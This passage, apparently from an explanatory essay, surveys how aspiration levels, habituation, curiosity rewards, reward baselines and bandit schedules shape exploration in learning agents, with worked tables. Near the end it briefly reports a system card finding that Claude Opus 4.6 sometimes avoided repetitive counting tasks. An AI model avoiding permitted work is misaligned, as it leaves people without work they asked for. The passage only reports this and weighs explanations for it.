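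The agents are model-free learners that estimate how much reward each move will lead to. They usually make the move with the highest estimate but choose at random on a fixed share of steps. Each estimate starts at 0 and includes later rewards, which count for 1 percent less with each step of delay.

Dubey and colleagues use a corridor of four places to explain the effect of an aspiration. The agent starts at place 1. Food at place 4 gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there, and the other places give 0. With an aspiration of 0.95, an agent that only compares receives −0.95 at every empty place and +0.05 at the food.

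Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent keeps a rating for each place. Each time it receives a subjective reward at a place, it moves that place's rating a tenth of the way toward the reward. It always goes to the highest-rated place within reach.

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 (food) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After visiting place 1 | −0.095 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After visiting place 2 | −0.095 | −0.095 | 0 | 0 |
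| After visiting place 3 | −0.095 | −0.095 | −0.095 | 0 |
| After visiting place 4 | −0.095 | −0.095 | −0.095 | +0.005 |

The place ahead always has a rating of 0 and the places behind have negative ratings, so the agent goes straight to the food in three moves and stays there. An agent with plain reward rates every empty place 0, so it has no reason to prefer any direction. If it chooses at random between going left, going right and staying, it takes 18 moves on average to reach the food. Dubey and colleagues' agents rate moves rather than places, so even the comparing agent makes some wrong moves first.

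Comparison leads to exploration here only because the agent doesn't apply its aspiration to places it hasn't tried. If untried places had also started at −0.95, every place without food would have looked the same and the agent would have wandered. The agent makes the same mistake as a person who has got used to their present job but still judges other jobs by an old standard. The mistake is useful here because the agent knows nothing about the places ahead.

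### Food that stays and food that moves

Dubey and colleagues ran their main simulations in a grid of 49 squares with walls, some poison and some squares that were hard to leave. They tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with a range of aspirations, learning rates and amounts of random exploration. They reported results for the best agent of each kind, averaged over 100 grids.

| | Plain reward | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
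|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays, agent can stay with it (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food stays, agent jumps to a random square after each meal (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

When the food stayed in one place, nearly all the benefit came from comparison. Agents that only habituated scored close to those given plain reward, which fits the argument that resetting a reference point doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to look elsewhere.

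The best aspiration was 0.9 when the agent could remain at the food and 0.05 when it had to find its way back after every meal, close to the average reward per step that the comparing agents earned (about 0.84 and 0.06). In these two tasks, a useful aspiration was roughly what a competent agent could expect to earn. The marginal value theorem is similar in that a foraging bird should judge its current intake against the average it can expect.

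When the food moved, the plain agent did badly because it valued the old food square so highly. We can calculate how long each agent would take to give up on that square. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the aspiration is 0.95, each term in use has a weight of 1, and the only alternative is an untried move with an estimate of 0.

| | Estimate for staying at the food, once settled | Visits after the food has gone until the estimate reaches 0 |
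|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 100 | Never (about 690 to fall by half) |
| Comparison only | 5 | About 50 |
| Expectation and comparison | 1.04 | 7 |

The settled estimates are the ones Dubey and colleagues report. The comparing agent's estimate initially falls by 0.1 per visit, no faster than the plain agent's, but it has a much shorter distance to fall. Adding expectation lowers the settled estimate further and doubles the initial rate of fall, because the reward then falls short of the agent's expectation as well as its aspiration.

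This is the clearest case in which something like hedonic adaptation helps a learner. An agent that had adapted to the food was quicker to leave once the food was gone, but adaptation didn't make it leave while food remained.

### Too much comparison

Comparison alone worked less well in a grid of 169 squares, where the agent jumped to a random square after each meal and food was harder to find. Over 12,500 steps, an agent that only compared scored 103, and one that also used expectation scored 130. An agent that used only plain reward did very poorly.

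The comparing agent seemed to develop an aversion to food. In a simplified version of this grid, where every meal returned it to its starting area, it often visited the squares beside the food without stepping onto the food itself. From one adjacent square, its preferred route to the food took three steps instead of one. Each return to the start brought another slightly negative reward, and these accumulated until the agent avoided eating because it would be sent back there.

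Dubey and colleagues reproduced this in the four-place corridor by setting the aspiration at 0.6, three times the best value. The agent moved correctly at step 20, had begun to turn back or stay put by step 60, and was moving correctly again by step 100. The aversion was temporary, but an agent with a short lifetime might run out of steps before it recovered.

Expectation prevents the aversion by limiting how pessimistic the agent can become. Once the agent expects something bad, receiving nothing is better than expected. An agent that only compared outcomes with an aspiration of 0.6 would eventually estimate every move at −60 if it never found food again. With an expectation term of equal weight, the estimates would stop falling at about −0.59. Adaptation to bad outcomes helps here because the agent's dissatisfaction no longer leads it toward something better. For the player stuck on the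 worse arm, it would remove a reason to leave.

Another remedy is to lower the aspiration once the agent has learned its environment. Reducing it by 10 percent halfway through the comparing agent's lifetime raised its score in the simplified grid from 132 to 145. *The pursuit of happiness* describes this as better than adding expectation, but it reports the same score for both remedies to two decimal places.

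### Aspirations against an explicit rule

Dubey and colleagues also compared these agents with the upper confidence bound rule, using a bandit with ten arms. The best arm gave an average reward of 1, with a standard deviation of 1, so always choosing it would earn about 5,000 over 5,000 plays. In one version of the task, the other arms' averages were fixed between −1 and 0.9; in another, they all lay between 0.87 and 0.97; in a third, they started widely spread and changed places halfway through.

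| | Widely spread arms | Nearly equal arms | Sudden change halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 4,384 | 4,792 | 4,191 |
| Fixed aspiration | 4,649 | 4,786 | 4,561 |
| Changing aspiration | 4,796 | 4,791 | 4,559 |
| Upper confidence bound | 4,876 | Chose the best arm more often than the others | Did worse than the comparing agents after the change |

The explicit rule did best when the arms were widely spread. It fell about 124 short of 5,000, compared with 204 for the agent whose aspiration rose from 2 to 3.5 over the first 200 plays. The internal signal was a fairly good substitute, but unlike the explicit rule, it needed a search to find the right aspiration for every stage of the run.

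The comparing agents did better than the standard rule after the sudden change. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't surprising, because the standard rule assumes that averages never change. The result doesn't show that comparing rewards with an aspiration would beat other explicit rules that allow for change.

When the arms were nearly equal, comparison made the agents dissatisfied without helping them earn more than the plain agent. They compared rewards with a target of 3.5, but the arms paid about 1, so their average subjective reward was around −2.5 per play. Better choices could have gained them little, since a player who chose at random would still have earned about 4,640. Dubey and colleagues liken this to the "paradox of choice", in which people with many similar options become unhappy without choosing any better.

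In a further test, every arm's average drifted at random on every play. The best strategy the search found was to start the aspiration at 1.5 and raise it by 0.005 on every play. An agent using this strategy earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for an agent using plain reward and 30,880 for one with a fixed aspiration of 5. By the last play, its aspiration had reached about 26.5, although it had earned only about 7 per play on average.

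### Does better performance require dissatisfaction?

Dubey and colleagues treat subjective reward as a simple stand-in for the agent's momentary happiness. By this measure, the agent that earned the most of any they tested in the drifting bandit grew steadily less happy. In the grids, agents with very low aspirations were happy and those with very high aspirations were miserable, but both did poorly. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1, for example, would receive a subjective reward of +0.1 at an empty square and would probably never find the food. The best performers were moderately unhappy, at least until they learned where the food was.

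Dubey and colleagues conclude that it may be optimal for agents not to be always happy. But agents might explore in the same way without being dissatisfied. An agent that starts with high estimates of every move will favor moves it hasn't tried, because experience hasn't lowered those estimates. Engineers call this optimistic initialization, and Singh and colleagues use it to explain why penalizing hunger helps.

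*The pursuit of happiness* reports a comparison in which aspirations could not be reduced to optimistic starting estimates. Yet for an agent that only compares, the learning rule implies that they are equivalent, provided the aspiration and learning rate stay fixed and the agent's life is not divided into episodes. With later steps counting for 99 percent as much as earlier ones, subtracting 0.95 from every reward lowers the long-run value of every move by

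0.95 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.95 × 100 = 95

An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 and starting estimates of 0 will therefore always rank its moves in the same order as a plain agent with starting estimates of 95. Their settled estimates for the food, 5 and 100, also differ by 95. The reported difference must come from agents outside these conditions or from the starting estimates that Dubey and colleagues tried.

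In the corridor, these two agents would behave identically, but one would receive −0.95 at each empty place and the other would receive 0. If subjective reward is happiness, only the first is unhappy during the search. For agents of this kind, the trade-off between performance and happiness results from starting every estimate at 0. The equivalence doesn't cover agents that use expectation or whose aspirations change, so they may still face a trade-off.

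Subjective reward is also a doubtful measure of happiness. Blain and Rutledge, in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, tested people in a task where the size of a reward and its probability were uncorrelated. Their momentary happiness depended on what they learned from outcomes rather than how much they received. This supports including something like the expectation term in a model of happiness, but it doesn't support treating everything an agent learns from as happiness. Dubey and colleagues note that their model does not clearly distinguish liking a reward from being motivated to get it.

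### How much the scores depend on the set-up

The plain agents could explore only by moving at random or choosing at random between equal estimates. Their low scores in the grids therefore show that some incentive to explore is much better than none, but not that an aspiration is better than other incentives. In the one test against an established explicit rule with fixed averages, the aspiration did worse.

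Dubey and colleagues also chose the best settings on the same 100 grids they used to report the scores. This makes any agent look somewhat better than it would on new grids, and it favors agents with more settings to adjust. An agent that used both expectation and comparison had about ten times as many combinations of weights and aspiration as one that only compared.

When the food moved, adding expectation to comparison raised the score by 177 points, but scores varied between grids with a standard deviation of over 500. With 100 grids, the difference is only about twice its standard error, so chance and the search may explain some of it. The advantage of comparison over plain reward was far too large to explain this way. In the drifting bandit, scores had a standard deviation of about 10,000, so a single agent's score would depend more on luck than on the agent's aspiration. But the averages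 came from 2,000 runs, so the differences between them are reliable.

Settings can sometimes carry over to new environments. Sorg and colleagues tuned a learner's reward for a grid with a dark room, where the learner couldn't tell exactly where it was, and then put the learner in a grid with a strong wind. It collected 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 with a reward tuned to the windy grid and 0.034 with plain reward. The two grids posed a similar problem, since in both the learner did best to avoid an area it couldn't model well. In Dubey and colleagues' work, by contrast, the best aspiration level ranged from 0.001 in a large grid to 0.9 in a small one, and a level that suited one grid would have worked badly in the other.

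None of these scores include the computation spent finding a good reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) distinguish weak mitigation, which means showing that a helpful reward exists, from strong mitigation, which means showing that it is worth the computation needed to find it. Dubey and colleagues' results show weak mitigation. Natural selection could spread its search over many generations, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to find a suitable aspiration during its own life.

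Bratman and colleagues built agents that do something similar. One part chooses actions, and another adjusts the subjective reward that guides those choices, based on how much objective reward they produce. In some simple environments and in the board game Othello, these agents did better than agents that spent the same computing time entirely on choosing actions. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) extends the optimal reward problem to rewards that depend on an agent's whole history, so a learned reward could in principle include an aspiration that rises or falls with experience.

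*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing internal rewards still fail in characteristic ways, though some may make up for one another's weaknesses, as expectation did for comparison in the large grid. Dubey and colleagues suggest letting a planning system set a trial-and-error learner's aspiration as conditions change. The planner would then need its own way to estimate how much better things could be.

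## What in machine learning already works like boredom or adaptation?

Dubey and colleagues modeled their agents' reward on human habituation and comparison. Other researchers have built similar signals, mainly to solve engineering problems. Some of these signals reward an agent less for encountering what it has already learned, which resembles boredom. Others subtract an agent's usual reward from the reward it has just received. This is close to the formula for hedonic adaptation, but engineers use it to stabilize learning rather than to encourage exploration.

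### Rewarding surprise

Many learning agents have a world model, a component that predicts the result of each action. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an earlier Schmidhuber design that rewarded the agent whenever this model was wrong. The agent would seek out situations it predicted badly. As its predictions there improved, the reward would shrink, and the agent would get "bored" and turn to something it couldn't yet predict.

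*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari video games. The agents didn't receive the score or any signal that a game had ended. Their only reward was the squared error in predicting a compressed description of the next screen. With one type of description, they still scored more than a random player in 75 percent of the Atari games. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict and which therefore gave them little reward. This worked like boredom, and the agents learned to avoid dying.

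### The noisy TV

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck on anything random. Suppose it can visit a corridor it has mastered, a room it can learn about, or a television that shows random numbers between 0 and 100. Its best guess for the television is always 50, so it keeps making errors there and earning reward for them.

| Prediction error on visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
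|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 77 |
| Television | 12 | 41 | 3 | 38 | 31 | 125 |

By the fifth visit, the room gives the agent almost no reward, while the television will keep giving about 25 per visit forever. The agent ends up watching the television and learning nothing, which engineers call the noisy TV problem.

Now suppose the reward is the fall in error since the previous visit.

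| Fall in error on visit | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room | 20 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 38 |
| Television | −29 | +38 | −35 | +7 | −19 |

Each total is the first error minus the last, because the errors in between cancel. The total reward is at most 40 for the room and 50 for the television, however long the agent watches, so the television's average reward per visit approaches zero. The mastered corridor and the unlearnable television both stop being attractive, and only the room is worth visiting while there is something to learn there.

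Burda and colleagues tested the trap in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Agents that learned from this reward alone never found it, while agents that also received reward for prediction errors typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

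This can happen even when the world isn't random. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent's errors can also stay high because its model is too simple or because it can't see everything that matters. A complicated but perfectly regular machine would hold such an agent's attention as well as a television would.

### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's 1991 paper replaced the reward for error with a reward for improvement. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) credits this idea as the first proposed solution to the noisy TV problem. The two designs are easy to confuse because another 1991 paper by Schmidhuber, with "curiosity and boredom" in its title, describes the reward for error. Schmidhuber (2010) dates the reward for error to 1990 and the reward for expected improvement to 1991.

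The television's payments in the second table swing between −35 and +38, so an agent that relied on single visits could easily mistake luck for learning. Schmidhuber's agent therefore has a second component, called a confidence module, that learns how large the world model's error usually is in each situation. The reward is

reward = expected error before learning from an observation − expected error afterwards

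The agent maximizes the sum of these rewards over time, with later ones counting for less. It can therefore cross a corridor where it learns nothing in order to reach a room where it expects to learn.

Schmidhuber tested the idea in a simulated world with 100 states, some of which responded predictably to the agent and some randomly. The world model's error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than when the agent moved at random, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its predictions could improve. The comparison doesn't measure the advantage over an agent rewarded for error.

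Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, provide a more recent test of that kind. Their agent updates its world model at regular intervals, and a separate network predicts how large the error would have been before the latest update. The reward is

reward = predicted log error of the previous model − log error of the present model

where the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual observation. Using logarithms means that the agent earns the same amount, about 1.39, when the squared error falls from 4 to 1 as when it falls from 0.04 to 0.01. In principle an agent could keep earning reward by perfecting predictions that are already good. In a simple test with images of digits, however, the reward fell to about zero within roughly 150 training steps, for random and predictable images alike.

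In another test, agents drove a simulated car in a valley, and Hou and colleagues measured how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent could take an extra action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

| What the agent earned reward for | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
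| Disagreement among several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Prediction error, using features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The agent in the last row ignored anything it couldn't influence, which would protect it from a television that changed by itself. It failed here because it controlled the source of the noise. Learning progress did much better with the noise, but it was worse than all three alternatives when there was no noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, since each average came from only five runs and the results varied widely.

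Learning progress did relatively better in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit. Agents rewarded for it visited about 1,434 of them when one wall showed random pixels, more than agents using any rival method. Without the random pixels, the reported averages imply about 1,269, almost the same as the best rival's 1,276. In these tests, the main benefit of rewarding learning progress was resistance to distraction.

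Hou and colleagues also tested their agent on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. The internal reward gradually decayed as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then rose sharply when the agent entered an unfamiliar part of the game. If boredom signaled the value of exploring, we would want it to follow this pattern, setting in as the internal reward decayed and lifting when it rose.

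### Getting bored of a habit

In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2018), boredom depends on whether the agent's own behavior has become predictable. The agent has two models. One predicts what will happen given the current situation and the agent's action. The other, called the meta-model, predicts what will happen without the action as an input, so it has to learn what the agent usually does.

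Yu and colleagues compare the agent to someone throwing a ball for a dog. The dog learns to anticipate the throws, and the person has to invent new ones to keep the game interesting. They measure how far the meta-model is from the better-informed model using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Boredom corresponds to learning that reduces this gap, and the reward is the amount by which the gap falls:

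reward = gap before learning − gap after learning

For example, suppose the agent always throws left and the informed model gives probability 1 to the place where the ball will land. If the meta-model gives that place probability p, the gap is ln(1/p).

| Meta-model's probability for the actual outcome | 25% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Reward for the latest improvement | | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

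The agent soon gets almost no reward for throwing left. It has a reason to switch to throwing right, because the meta-model would fail to predict the result and would have a new gap to close.

People find boredom unpleasant, but this agent earns its reward while becoming bored. Yu, Chang and Kanai explain that their 2019 version plans to visit situations where it will get bored quickly, because it learns fastest there. They also connect the model to Kurzban and colleagues' account of opportunity costs. An agent whose actions no longer reveal anything new could stop acting to save effort, but theirs looks for new things to do.

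Yu and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated landscape where one area pulled it in and others pushed it away. Each agent gathered its own experience for 30,000 steps, then spent another 30,000 learning from it. The researchers then measured how accurately it could predict movement across the whole landscape, averaging over 128 runs.

| Agent | Final prediction error |
|---|---|
| Reward for boredom, as above | 1.24% |
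| Reward for learning progress | 1.29% |
| Rewards copied from the bored agent at the same time step, but attached to other actions | 1.30% |
| Random rewards | 1.63% |
| Random movement | 22.1% |
| Model trained on evenly spread data | 0.84% |

Boredom gave the best result of any agent that explored for itself, but its advantage over learning progress, though statistically reliable, was only 0.05 percentage points. Most of the improvement over random movement didn't require boredom, since an agent that learned from meaningless random rewards also reduced the error from 22.1 to 1.63 percent. The copied rewards did almost as well as learning progress, which suggests that the size and timing of rewards mattered more than which actions earned them. The landscape contained no randomness, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of boredom would protect an agent from a noisy TV.

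### What happens when the boredom is removed

Removing boredom from an agent that depends on it shows more directly what boredom contributes. Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues (2022) did this in *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning* with an agent that draws its own map, placing locations close together if it can move quickly between them. The agent learns skills for traveling in different directions on the map and earns more reward the farther a series of skills takes it from its starting point.

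Erraqabi and colleagues add a "boredom term" that shrinks the map along routes the agent has traveled with its skills. Suppose the end of a familiar corridor is 10 units away on the map and an unfamiliar spot around the corner is 8. Without the boredom term, the agent would keep going to the end of the corridor because the reward there is larger. The term shortens the corridor on the map with each trip, and once its end is only 7 units away, the spot around the corner offers more reward.

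With the term, the agent explored all three simulated mazes completely. Without it, the agent explored only one of the two branches in a T-shaped maze, stopped at the end of the first corridor in a U-shaped maze, and stopped after the second room in a four-room maze. It stopped exploring because the places it hadn't seen were closer on its map than the farthest place it had seen.

This is good evidence that the boredom term matters to this agent, but boredom may not be the only reason. Erraqabi and colleagues also removed the term from an agent that could start anywhere and so didn't need to explore, and that agent's map was wrong too. In the U-shaped maze, for example, the map placed the far end closer to the start than a corner the agent would have to pass on the way. The first agent may therefore have explored less without the term partly because its map was worse. It's also hard to say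 how large the effect was, because the researchers showed the results as pictures of the maps rather than counts of places visited.

### Restlessness and unfinished places

An agent can get bored too easily. Hou and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, combine the two kinds of reward as follows:

total reward = task reward + β × internal reward

Suppose an agent is in a place where it gets a task reward of 1 per step and has nothing left to learn. A new corridor gives no task reward but an internal reward of 3, which is multiplied by a weight β. If β is 0.5, the corridor is worth 1.5 and the agent leaves. If there is always another new corridor, the agent never stays to collect the task reward. If β is 0.1, the corridor is worth only 0.3 and the agent stays, but it would also ignore a corridor that led to something better.

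The underlying problem is that these internal rewards don't account for what the agent needs. In some Atari games, such as *Ice Hockey*, Burda and colleagues' agents trained only on curiosity could do worse than a random player because exploring had little to do with scoring. Adding the internal reward, weighted at 0.01, to the game score helped in four of the five games they tried where points were rare.

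The opposite mistake is to leave a place before exhausting it. One cause is a temporary plateau, like the violinist's. An agent may also use up the reward on the way to a place it hasn't finished exploring. For example, an agent in a building with two wings of 100 rooms each might explore 30 rooms of the left wing, then wander into the right wing and explore all of it. To reach the 31st room on the left, it has to pass through 30 rooms that no longer give any reward. If a reward loses 10 percent of its value with each step of delay, a reward of 1 beyond those rooms is worth only about 0.04 at the entrance. The agent may never go back, although most of the left wing is still new.

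### Subtracting a baseline

Engineers also use operations that resemble hedonic adaptation. One occurs in policy-gradient learning, in which an agent adjusts its probability of taking each action according to the result. The standard rule is

change in θ = α × (G − b) × ∇ ln π(a)

θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the agent's behavior, α is the learning rate, G is the total reward that followed the action, and ∇ ln π(a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. The baseline, b, is usually the agent's estimate of how much reward to expect from its current situation. As the agent improves, b rises, so the same reward strengthens an action less than it once did.

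To see what the baseline does, suppose action A always gives a reward of 101, action B always gives 100, and the agent is equally likely to choose either. Raising a single number, θ, makes A more likely. The last factor in the rule is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The table leaves out the learning rate, which multiplies every entry.

| Baseline | Change after choosing A | Change after choosing B | Average change |
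|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50.5 | −50 | +0.25 |
| 100.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 110 | −4.5 | +5 | +0.25 |

On average, the agent learns to prefer A at the same rate whatever the baseline is. But with a baseline of 0, every payment strongly reinforces whatever the agent has just done, and the resulting swings in its preferences obscure A's small advantage. With a baseline of 100.5, every trial moves the agent toward A. The baseline makes learning more reliable without changing the agent's goal, much as resetting a person's reference point doesn't change how they rank their options.

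The table also shows that a baseline can affect exploration when the learning rate is high. If the baseline is far too low, an agent that tries B first becomes much more likely to choose B again and may take a long time to discover that A is better. If the baseline is too high, the agent moves away from whatever it has just tried, like an agent with a high aspiration level. A baseline that matches the agent's expectations has neither effect, so accurate adaptation does not push the agent toward unfamiliar options.

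### Centering rewards

Some tasks have no natural end, such as controlling the temperature of a building. In reward centering, which Naik and colleagues described in 2024, an agent in such a task subtracts its average reward from each reward before learning from it. In the simplest version, it updates the average as follows:

new average = old average + η × (latest reward − old average)

This is the equation for the encyclopedia salesman's adaptation level, with η in place of a.

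Centering rewards helps because it removes a large number that carries no useful information. Suppose an agent alternates between two situations that give rewards of 11 and 9, and each later reward counts for 99 percent as much as the one before. Without centering, the long-run values are about 1,000.5 and 999.5, so the agent has to learn a difference of 1 between two numbers near 1,000. If it subtracts the average of 10 from each reward, the values are about +0.5 and −0.5.

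As with a fixed aspiration, subtracting the same amount from the reward at every step of an endless task doesn't change how the agent ranks its options, so the agent has no new reason to prefer something unfamiliar. In a task that can end, the subtraction could change the agent's choices, because it would penalize longer attempts more than shorter ones.

Centering can still cause some exploration by accident if the agent's estimates all start at 0. The estimate for an action that gives less reward than average then falls below 0, so untried actions look better, as they did in Dubey and colleagues' corridor.

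### Comparing answers within a group

Developers now use a similar comparison to train language models to reason. In group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same problem. A checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training program then calculates

score of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

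and makes answers with positive scores more likely. With eight answers to a problem, the scores are as follows.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Score of each correct answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

A correct answer gets a high score when the model rarely succeeds and a low one once success is normal, so the reward for a given achievement fades, as in hedonic adaptation. Dividing by the standard deviation also stretches small differences, as a narrow happiness scale did for Rayo and Becker's hunter-gatherer. If half the answers earn 0.50 and half earn 0.51, their scores are −1 and +1. Burda and colleagues had similarly rescaled the difference between results and expectations in their curious agents to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

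Problems that the model always solves and problems that it never solves both produce scores of zero. A reward for learning progress is likewise zero for anything mastered or unlearnable. But Schmidhuber's agent responds by going somewhere else, while a language model in training doesn't usually choose its next problem. If nobody removes a mastered problem from the training set, the model keeps receiving it and learns nothing from it. The scores also don't reward novelty, so a correct answer gets the same score whether or not its method is unusual.

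### Language models left to themselves

We can't tell from these training methods whether a finished language model will behave as if it were bored, and the simplest evidence suggests that it may do the opposite. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) reports that models that always chose highly probable words often got stuck repeating a phrase. Each repetition made the next one more probable, whereas a bored writer would find the phrase less attractive each time. Developers can reduce such loops by choosing words more randomly or penalizing words that have already appeared, but they add these rules from outside the model.

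Loops can also occur in longer tasks. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. Even the better models sometimes misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some then went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. A signal that made an unproductive activity less attractive over time might have helped.

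Models do not always repeat themselves when they have nothing to do, however. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models memory and let them run without a task. Some organized projects, while others investigated their own thinking or wrote about their own nature. The activity depended strongly on the model. This looks more varied than a loop, but a model that returns to the same kind of activity in every run isn't exploring widely.

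Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a similar pattern in conversation. When two copies of the model talked to each other without a set topic, they nearly always turned to consciousness and their own existence. They often went on to express gratitude and discuss spiritual themes, and some conversations ended in symbols or silence. Anthropic says it did not intentionally train the model to do this. Boredom might have led the copies to change the subject as it became familiar, but each reply seems to have made similar replies more likely.

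Some evidence suggests that models avoid certain tasks. The same system card reports that Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid harmful tasks when it had alternatives, but this has little to do with repetition. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that the model sometimes avoided tasks that required a lot of counting or similar repetitive effort.

That behavior doesn't show that the model found counting unpleasant. Language models make mistakes in long counts, so training may have taught this one to look for another method. It may also have learned from human writing that people dislike such work, or learned to prefer shorter answers. A model's statement that it is bored is no better evidence of feeling, because its training data contains many such statements by people.

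Researchers could test whether a model has something that functions like boredom without settling whether it feels anything. They could give it the same simple task a random number of times, then offer it another task that is sometimes informative and sometimes not. If the model had a boredom-like signal, it should switch more often after more repetitions, even when it has made no mistakes and has no more text to read. If the signal also tracked the value of information, the model should switch mainly when the other task could provide information it would need later.

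## When does an explicit schedule beat an internal signal?

The upper confidence bound rule beat agents with aspirations in one of Dubey and colleagues' bandit tasks, but it did worse after a sudden change because it assumes that average rewards stay fixed. Other explicit schedules suit other conditions. Every such schedule works well only if its designer knows certain things about the environment in advance.

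### What a schedule must know

One of the simplest schedules makes some of the agent's choices random and reduces the random share over time. Liquin and Gopnik note that most algorithms for the exploration problem explore mainly at the beginning.

Suppose two arms give average rewards of 0.8 and 0.3. A random choice between them loses 0.25 on average relative to the better arm. If 10 percent of plays are always random, the player loses about 250 over 10,000 plays. If instead the first 20 plays are random and each later play n is random with probability 20/n, the player makes about 144 random choices in 10,000 plays and loses about 36. The next 10,000 plays add only about 14 more random choices.

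The number 20 suits arms this far apart. If they paid 0.52 and 0.50, the player would learn little from 144 random choices about which was better, and could settle on the wrong one. Auer and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of schedule, but it requires the player to supply a number no larger than the gap between the best arm and the next best. The schedule is also designed for arms that don't change. By the 10,000th play, the player tries the other arm about once in every 1,000 plays, so it could take a very long time to notice that the arm had improved.

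The Gittins index, named after the mathematician John Gittins, gives an exact solution to one version of the bandit problem. An arm's index is the fixed payment per play that would be just as attractive as the arm, if the player could try the arm and switch to the payment at any time. To calculate it, we choose the stopping rule that makes this ratio as large as possible:

index = expected discounted reward before stopping / expected discounted number of plays before stopping

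For example, an arm might be equally likely to pay 1 every time or 0 every time, with each later play counting for 90 percent as much as the one before. The player should stop after one play if the arm pays 0 and continue forever if it pays 1. The expected discounted reward is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the expected discounted number of plays is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. The index is 5/5.5, or about 0.91, so the player should try this arm before one that is certain to pay 0.9, even though its expected reward per play is only 0.5. If each later play counted for half as much as the one before, the index would fall to about 0.67.

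The player calculates an index for each arm separately and plays the arm with the highest. This saves a great deal of work. With ten arms that can each be in 100 states, a player who planned for every combination would have to consider 100 million trillion of them, but there are only 1,000 indexes to calculate. The policy is optimal under the following conditions:

- The player plays one arm at a time, and switching costs nothing.
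- An arm changes only when the player plays it.
- Playing one arm reveals nothing about the others.
- Play continues forever, and later rewards lose a constant share of their value with each step.
- The player starts with the right probabilities for what each arm might be like.

The fourth condition fails for a visitor who leaves town after eleven evenings. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) calls bandits that meet the second condition rested, and these include Gittins's. In restless bandits, the arms change whether or not anyone plays them. The moving arm in Agrawal and colleagues' example was restless, so the index's guarantee does not apply there.

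For restless arms, a player can give old rewards less weight. Suppose each reward loses 1 percent of its weight with every further play. The total weight of all past plays then never exceeds 100, so the player never becomes certain. If an arm's past plays have a total weight of 50 and the player ignores the arm for 300 plays, that weight falls to about 2.5. In the upper confidence bound formula, that drop raises the arm's bonus from 0.43 to 1.9, so the player will probably check it again.

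Setting this rule requires knowing roughly how long a reward stays informative. With a weight of 99 percent, the player would react too slowly to arms that changed every 20 plays and would keep needlessly checking arms that never changed. Choosing the speed of hedonic adaptation, as in the encyclopedia salesman's case, requires the same knowledge.

### Options that wear out and recover

Some options change because the agent uses them. *Rotting Bandits* (2017) considers arms whose reward falls the more they are played and never recovers. A player who knows how each arm will decline should always choose the one with the highest next reward, because no arm improves with waiting. For a player who doesn't know, the paper recommends averaging only the latest rewards from each arm, since older ones would overstate its current reward. A feeling that fell along with the reward could produce much the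 same behavior.

Taking the best immediate reward can be a mistake when options regain value while unused. In *Recovering Bandits* (2019), an option's reward depends on the time since it was last chosen. For example, a diner might choose each day between a plain meal that is always worth 5 and a favorite dish that they enjoy more after a break.

| Days since the last favorite meal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
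|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the favorite dish | 1 | 7 | 11 | 12 |

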